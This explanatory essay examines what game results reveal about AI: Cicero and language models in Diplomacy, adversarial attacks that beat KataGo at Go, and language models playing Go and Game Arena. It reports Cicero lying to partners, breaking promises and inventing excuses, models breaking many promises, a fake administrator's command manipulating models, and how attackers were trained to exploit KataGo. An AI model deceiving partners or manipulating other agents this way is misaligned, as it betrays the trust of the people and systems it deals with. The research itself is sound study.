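A player's score in Diplomacy depends on how well the other six play and whether they cooperate, and a program can score well through good tactics without being persuasive. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate tactical skill from persuasiveness in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

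The first experiment was 180 games in which copies of Cicero played each other. Three of the seven copies could send messages, which were ordinary English, information about moves only, or random messages from old games. The most useful kind gained a player only about 0.2 supply centres more than random messages did, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. But copies of Cicero already plan in the same way, so they may have less to discuss than people do.

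The researchers also ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. The copies won 20 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good.

To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned orders before negotiating, then compared these with their final orders. People changed their plans to include a move suggested by another person 21% of the time, but only 11% of the time when Cicero suggested it. Unlike players in the original league, these people knew they were playing against a program, and they often worked out which players it controlled, so distrust may explain some of the difference.

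These results suggest that Cicero won mainly through tactics. They don't show that it could have stayed silent and done equally well against people, because the researchers compared different kinds of messages only in games between copies of Cicero.

### Did Cicero deceive its partners?

Lying is part of Diplomacy, but Meta presented Cicero as an honest player. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and one of its developers, Mike Lewis, said it would "never intentionally backstab" them. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined records of its games and concluded that it was an "expert liar".

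In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and trick England. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When its servers failed for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

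Cicero could break promises even when its messages matched its plans, because it recalculated its plan during negotiations and didn't have to keep promises based on the old one. This may explain the attack on Russia. Park and colleagues argue that it can't explain the North Sea promise, which Cicero made after planning the attack with Germany. The promise may instead have been a mistake by the language model that the filters missed. In a small test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65% of them.

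Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth, so a program can deceive without intending to. Lewis's claim was only about intentional backstabbing. They therefore disagree partly about what counts as deception, although Lewis's claim is hard to reconcile with the North Sea game.

Cicero's plans also covered only moves, so matching messages to them couldn't prevent a false story about a girlfriend. Zijlstra describes another case, in which Cicero planned something a partner would dislike, its filters often rejected every honest message, and it said nothing. On the next turn, it would often apologise for not having seen the partner's message in time. It probably learned this excuse from people in its training data, and partners often believed it.

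Cicero seems to have broken promises about specific moves less often than people did. Wongkamjan and colleagues' software detected a broken promise in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These figures are rough, since a check found that only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it couldn't detect broken alliances. The people in those games still marked 14% of Cicero's messages as suspected lies, compared with 7% of messages from other people.

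### Tests of language models

Researchers have since tested general-purpose language models with no special training in Diplomacy. Early in 2025, many couldn't manage the basics. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) gave models a minimal version of the game in which no opponents made decisions, and only OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o finished it.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) made the full game easier for models by describing the board in text and listing the legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model. The model playing France scored a point for each year it survived, up to 25, and for each supply centre it held at the end, with a bonus for winning early. A model that survived to the end with 16 centres would score 41.

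| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 |

The margins of error for the top models are around 3 points, so their order is uncertain. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was 0.6 points with messages and 3.1 without them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships with other players may have made it less likely to attack them.

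Instructions also made a large difference. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with ordinary instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions that strongly encouraged it to attack. A model may therefore score low because it needed better instructions rather than because it couldn't plan.

Results also depend on the choice of opponents. In a separate experiment, models had to persuade copies of Mistral-Small to become less hostile. Lying worked 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command worked 31%. A person would probably ignore such a command, so success at persuading a weak model is poor evidence of diplomatic skill.

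Duffy and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether four of the models kept their promises. On average, the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. Promises to support another unit were among the least reliable, with 66% to 76% broken, but models often wrote invalid support orders, so some of these failures were probably mistakes rather than betrayals.

The 2026 work includes newer models but gives less direct evidence of their strength. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.4 stayed at five centres for 13 phases, while a specially trained program, COS-PLAY, grew from four to six. Their units were in different parts of the map, so their progress isn't directly comparable. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies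 of Claude Opus 4.6, each given a different character, played a variant set in ancient China with 27 supply centres. Because the same model played every seat, this design can show how the characters and starting positions affect the game, but not how well Claude would play against people or other models.

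## What strength at Go does and does not show

People who treat a win at Go as evidence of something more general rely on an argument like this:

1. Playing Go well requires a general skill, such as planning or judgement.
2. The program plays Go well.
3. The program therefore has that skill.
4. The skill is also useful outside Go.

Chess had already exposed a weakness in this argument. People need judgement to play chess well, but Deep Blue won largely by brute-force search. A win shows that a program has a skill only if no program could win without it. Experiments with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, have since complicated even the claim that a program plays Go well.

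### How a weak player beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, they could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it.

Their training resembled self-play, with two changes. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A new program would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers began with early versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

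The first attacker exploited the scoring. KataGo was playing under computer rules that treat every stone left on the board as alive. The attacker left doomed stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo got no points for that territory. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. Human players would normally agree to remove the dead stones, so the trick is weak evidence about KataGo's judgement. The researchers blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result.

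A second attacker, trained against the corrected version, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and it often notices the danger only one move before losing the ring. The attack also works without the ban on passing:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
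|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching more positions helps KataGo, but searching 10 million takes over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

The attacker loses to amateurs at ordinary Go. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the attack from its game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server, and also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. By contrast, even Shin Jin-seo took a two-stone handicap against KataGo in ordinary play.

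KataGo shares this weakness with other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Other people have used the attack against both, and the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained against either. These rates are low, but a program that loses to amateurs would normally win almost no games against such opponents.

### Average and worst-case strength

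KataGo is very strong on average but weak in the worst case:

```
average strength     =  win rate over all opponents, weighted by
                        how often the program meets each one
worst-case strength  =  win rate against the opponent
                        that does best against it
```

Suppose a program plays 100 opponents equally often, winning 99% of its games against 99 of them and 3% against the last. Its average win rate is about 98%, but its worst is 3%. Matches against professionals can't reveal this weakness if none of them plays like the last opponent.

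Elo ratings also hide it, because they give each player a single number, and no single number fits the attacker's results. Its 97% win rate against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, but its losses to amateurs imply a rating far below KataGo's.

A perfect Go player would have no such weakness. Wang and colleagues knew that KataGo was not perfect, but they expected self-play to have removed the weaknesses that were easy to find. Finding the ring attack took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, which is a lot for an attacker to use. But once the attacking program had found it, a person could copy it without any computing.

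Bowling and colleagues could calculate the worst case for Cepheus, their limit poker program, but Go is far too large for that calculation. An attack on KataGo shows only that its worst case is at least that bad. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games may not care about its worst case, but average strength gives little assurance about a system that hostile people can study and attack repeatedly.

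### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved versions, and it won 47% of its games against one that searched 4,096 positions per move. The retrained attacker still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

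In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others, training new attackers against each. The table gives results when the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from chosen ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
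| A different type of neural network | 78% |

In each of the nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of the time after using about a quarter as much computing. The defence gave some protection. Another new attacker won 81% of its games when the final KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

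KataGo's developer had suggested that ring attacks might work because of the program's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. The network might therefore have learned a local test for whether stones are safe that fails on large groups. To test this idea, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals but still lost to ring attacks, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause.

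Researchers think self-play is a likely cause of this weakness. A program that plays only against itself never meets an opponent that plays differently, so it may rarely explore the positions these attacks use. But the programs trained to resist the attacks were trained on many examples of rings and still failed when the shape changed. An amateur who understands one of these attacks can defend against the others, because the differences between them hardly matter to a person.

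KataGo has trained for longer since these tests and may now be harder to beat this way. It can judge whether stones are safe in ordinary games, but the attacks show that it hadn't learned a rule as general as the one amateurs use. A program can therefore beat every human player in normal games without fully mastering a skill that those players have.

### A narrow range of skills

A program with every skill that Go requires might not be able to do much else. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, argues that classic board games exercise "only a very narrow range of human thinking skills", since players take turns on a grid where every move has an exact, predictable effect. The video game *Super Mario Bros.* also requires players to react quickly, understand what they see and predict how enemies will move. *StarCraft* adds hidden information, and *Skyrim* requires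 players to understand a story.

Togelius also doubts that progress on any single game, including a video game, is necessarily progress in AI. He gives the example of a car-racing competition whose leading programs at first used neural networks trained to keep the car on the track. Most of the best later entries used simple hand-written rules for steering and learned only the shape of the track. These later programs raced better, but their designers had mainly found a clever solution to one engineering problem. John McCarthy made a similar complaint in 1997, when he compared computer chess to breeding fruit flies for racing.

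To prevent this kind of specialisation, Togelius and his colleagues set up a competition in which programs play ten video games that the programmers have never seen. David Wilkins had proposed such a contest in 1991. Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers had developed largely for Go, did very well there. This is evidence against the strongest form of McCarthy's complaint, because work on one game had produced a method useful in unfamiliar ones.

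### What carried over from Go

AlphaGo can't play chess or do anything outside games, but researchers have applied its methods much more widely. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that AlphaGo's victory signalled that researchers had the techniques to start on real scientific problems. He runs DeepMind and has an interest in making this claim, but several later projects support it.

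In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor used a version of AlphaZero's method to search for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. DeepMind turned the problem into a single-player game. Each move adds one multiplication to a procedure, and the aim is to complete a correct procedure in as few moves as possible. For two 4×4 matrices, in a form of arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a procedure with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 in the best one previously known.

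AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, applied similar ideas to mathematics. It wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A partly finished proof was like a position in Go, and the next step was like a move. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated them into Lean.

Neither task has an opponent, so these methods don't need Go's two players or its zero-sum scoring. But both tasks have exact rules and a result that a computer can check. MuZero could already look ahead without using the rules, and DeepMind later used a version of it to compress YouTube videos. That version still trained on an automatic measure of success, based on the size and quality of the compressed video.

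Automatic checking matters because these programs learn from enormous numbers of attempts. No panel of experts could have judged all the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Writing a good history book or running a school has no equivalent of a final score. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Methods that depend on automatic checking would produce such a gap, although it may have other causes.

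AlphaFold, DeepMind's best-known work in biology, is weaker evidence that methods from Go transfer to other fields. It predicts the shapes of proteins, and it learned mainly from shapes that scientists had already measured. Like AlphaGo, it used deep neural networks, but it did not use tree search or learn by playing against itself.

### How language models play Go

If Go mainly required general reasoning, a language model that is good at mathematics should play it fairly well. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, gave models the moves of a game so far and asked for the next one. An answer counted as correct if it was among KataGo's candidate moves for that position. The table also shows scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

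| Model | Go moves correct | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% | 97.6% |
| o1-mini | 27.3% | 95.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | 79.8% |
| KataGo network imitating an 18-kyu beginner | 67.4% | n/a |
| LoGos, 7-billion-parameter version | 88.1% | 93.2% |

The first three are general models from 2025 or earlier, and all did worse than the imitation beginner. They had to work out the board position from a list of moves, so some of their mistakes may come from losing track of where the stones were.

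Ma and colleagues trained LoGos, a language model, on over 10 million positions analyzed by the Go program KataGo. They then let it reason about positions in ordinary language and rewarded it according to how highly KataGo ranked its chosen move. They judge that it plays about as well as human professionals. It also did well at mathematics, but its training had included mathematical reasoning, so this doesn't show that learning Go helped.

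LoGos's explanations can be wrong even when its moves are good. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) tested whether a version of LoGos could recognise atari, a move that leaves an enemy chain with only one liberty. The test used 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of one stone, so that the same move was atari in only one of them. The model called the move atari 73% of the time when it was and 60% of the time when it wasn't. It judged both positions correctly in only 15% of the pairs.

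Chen and colleagues found that their version of LoGos was bad at naming atari, though beginners learn to count liberties in their first lesson. This doesn't show that LoGos plays well without understanding the game, because they had trained their version further on Go terms and commentary and didn't check how that affected its play. The original may not have the same weakness.

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general models on life-and-death problems, in which the player must find the move that saves or kills a group. The models either chose from four moves or had to find the move themselves.

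| Player | Easy, four choices | Easy, no choices | Hard, four choices | Hard, no choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| Tree search without a neural network | 33% | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| KataGo, 200 positions searched | 97% | 49% | 58% | 42% |

Guessing among four choices would score 25%, so both language models were only a little better than chance on the hard multiple-choice problems. Gemini solved more of the easy problems than KataGo when neither had a list of choices. These problems suit amateurs of about 11 to 15 kyu, so KataGo's 49% can't be a fair measure of its strength. It normally plays whole games, where the best move may be in another part of the board. Bai and colleagues found that LoGos often played elsewhere instead of solving the problem.

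Both sets of questions cover single moves, not complete games. The results also leave out the strongest general models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

### Game Arena

Evaluations of general models now tend to use several games. Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle launched Game Arena with chess in 2025. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a ranking based on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, reasoning that people rarely have perfect information when they make real decisions.

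Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe a later set of ten games, which doesn't include Go:

| Type | Games |
|---|---|
| Two players, perfect information | Chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action |
| Two players, imperfect information | Poker, Dark Hex, Bargaining |
| Two teams of two | Word Association, Coin Game |

Half of these games have perfect information, so designers haven't abandoned the property. Researchers have solved two of them, checkers and Four in a Row, but both can still reveal differences in skill between general models, because a published solution doesn't make a language model play perfectly.

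Plomecka and colleagues also asked 15 AI researchers to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each game they knew requires six skills, including planning, spatial reasoning and understanding other players. The raters agreed fairly well, and their ratings help designers avoid choosing ten games that all test the same thing. But the ratings are opinions about what good play requires, and a program may find another way to win.

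To save resources, the organisers schedule fewer matches between two models once it is clear which is better, which cut the number of games by about 62%. The overall ranking gives each of the ten games equal weight and each model a single rating. It therefore measures average strength, and would not reveal a weakness like KataGo's unless one of the other models happened to exploit it.
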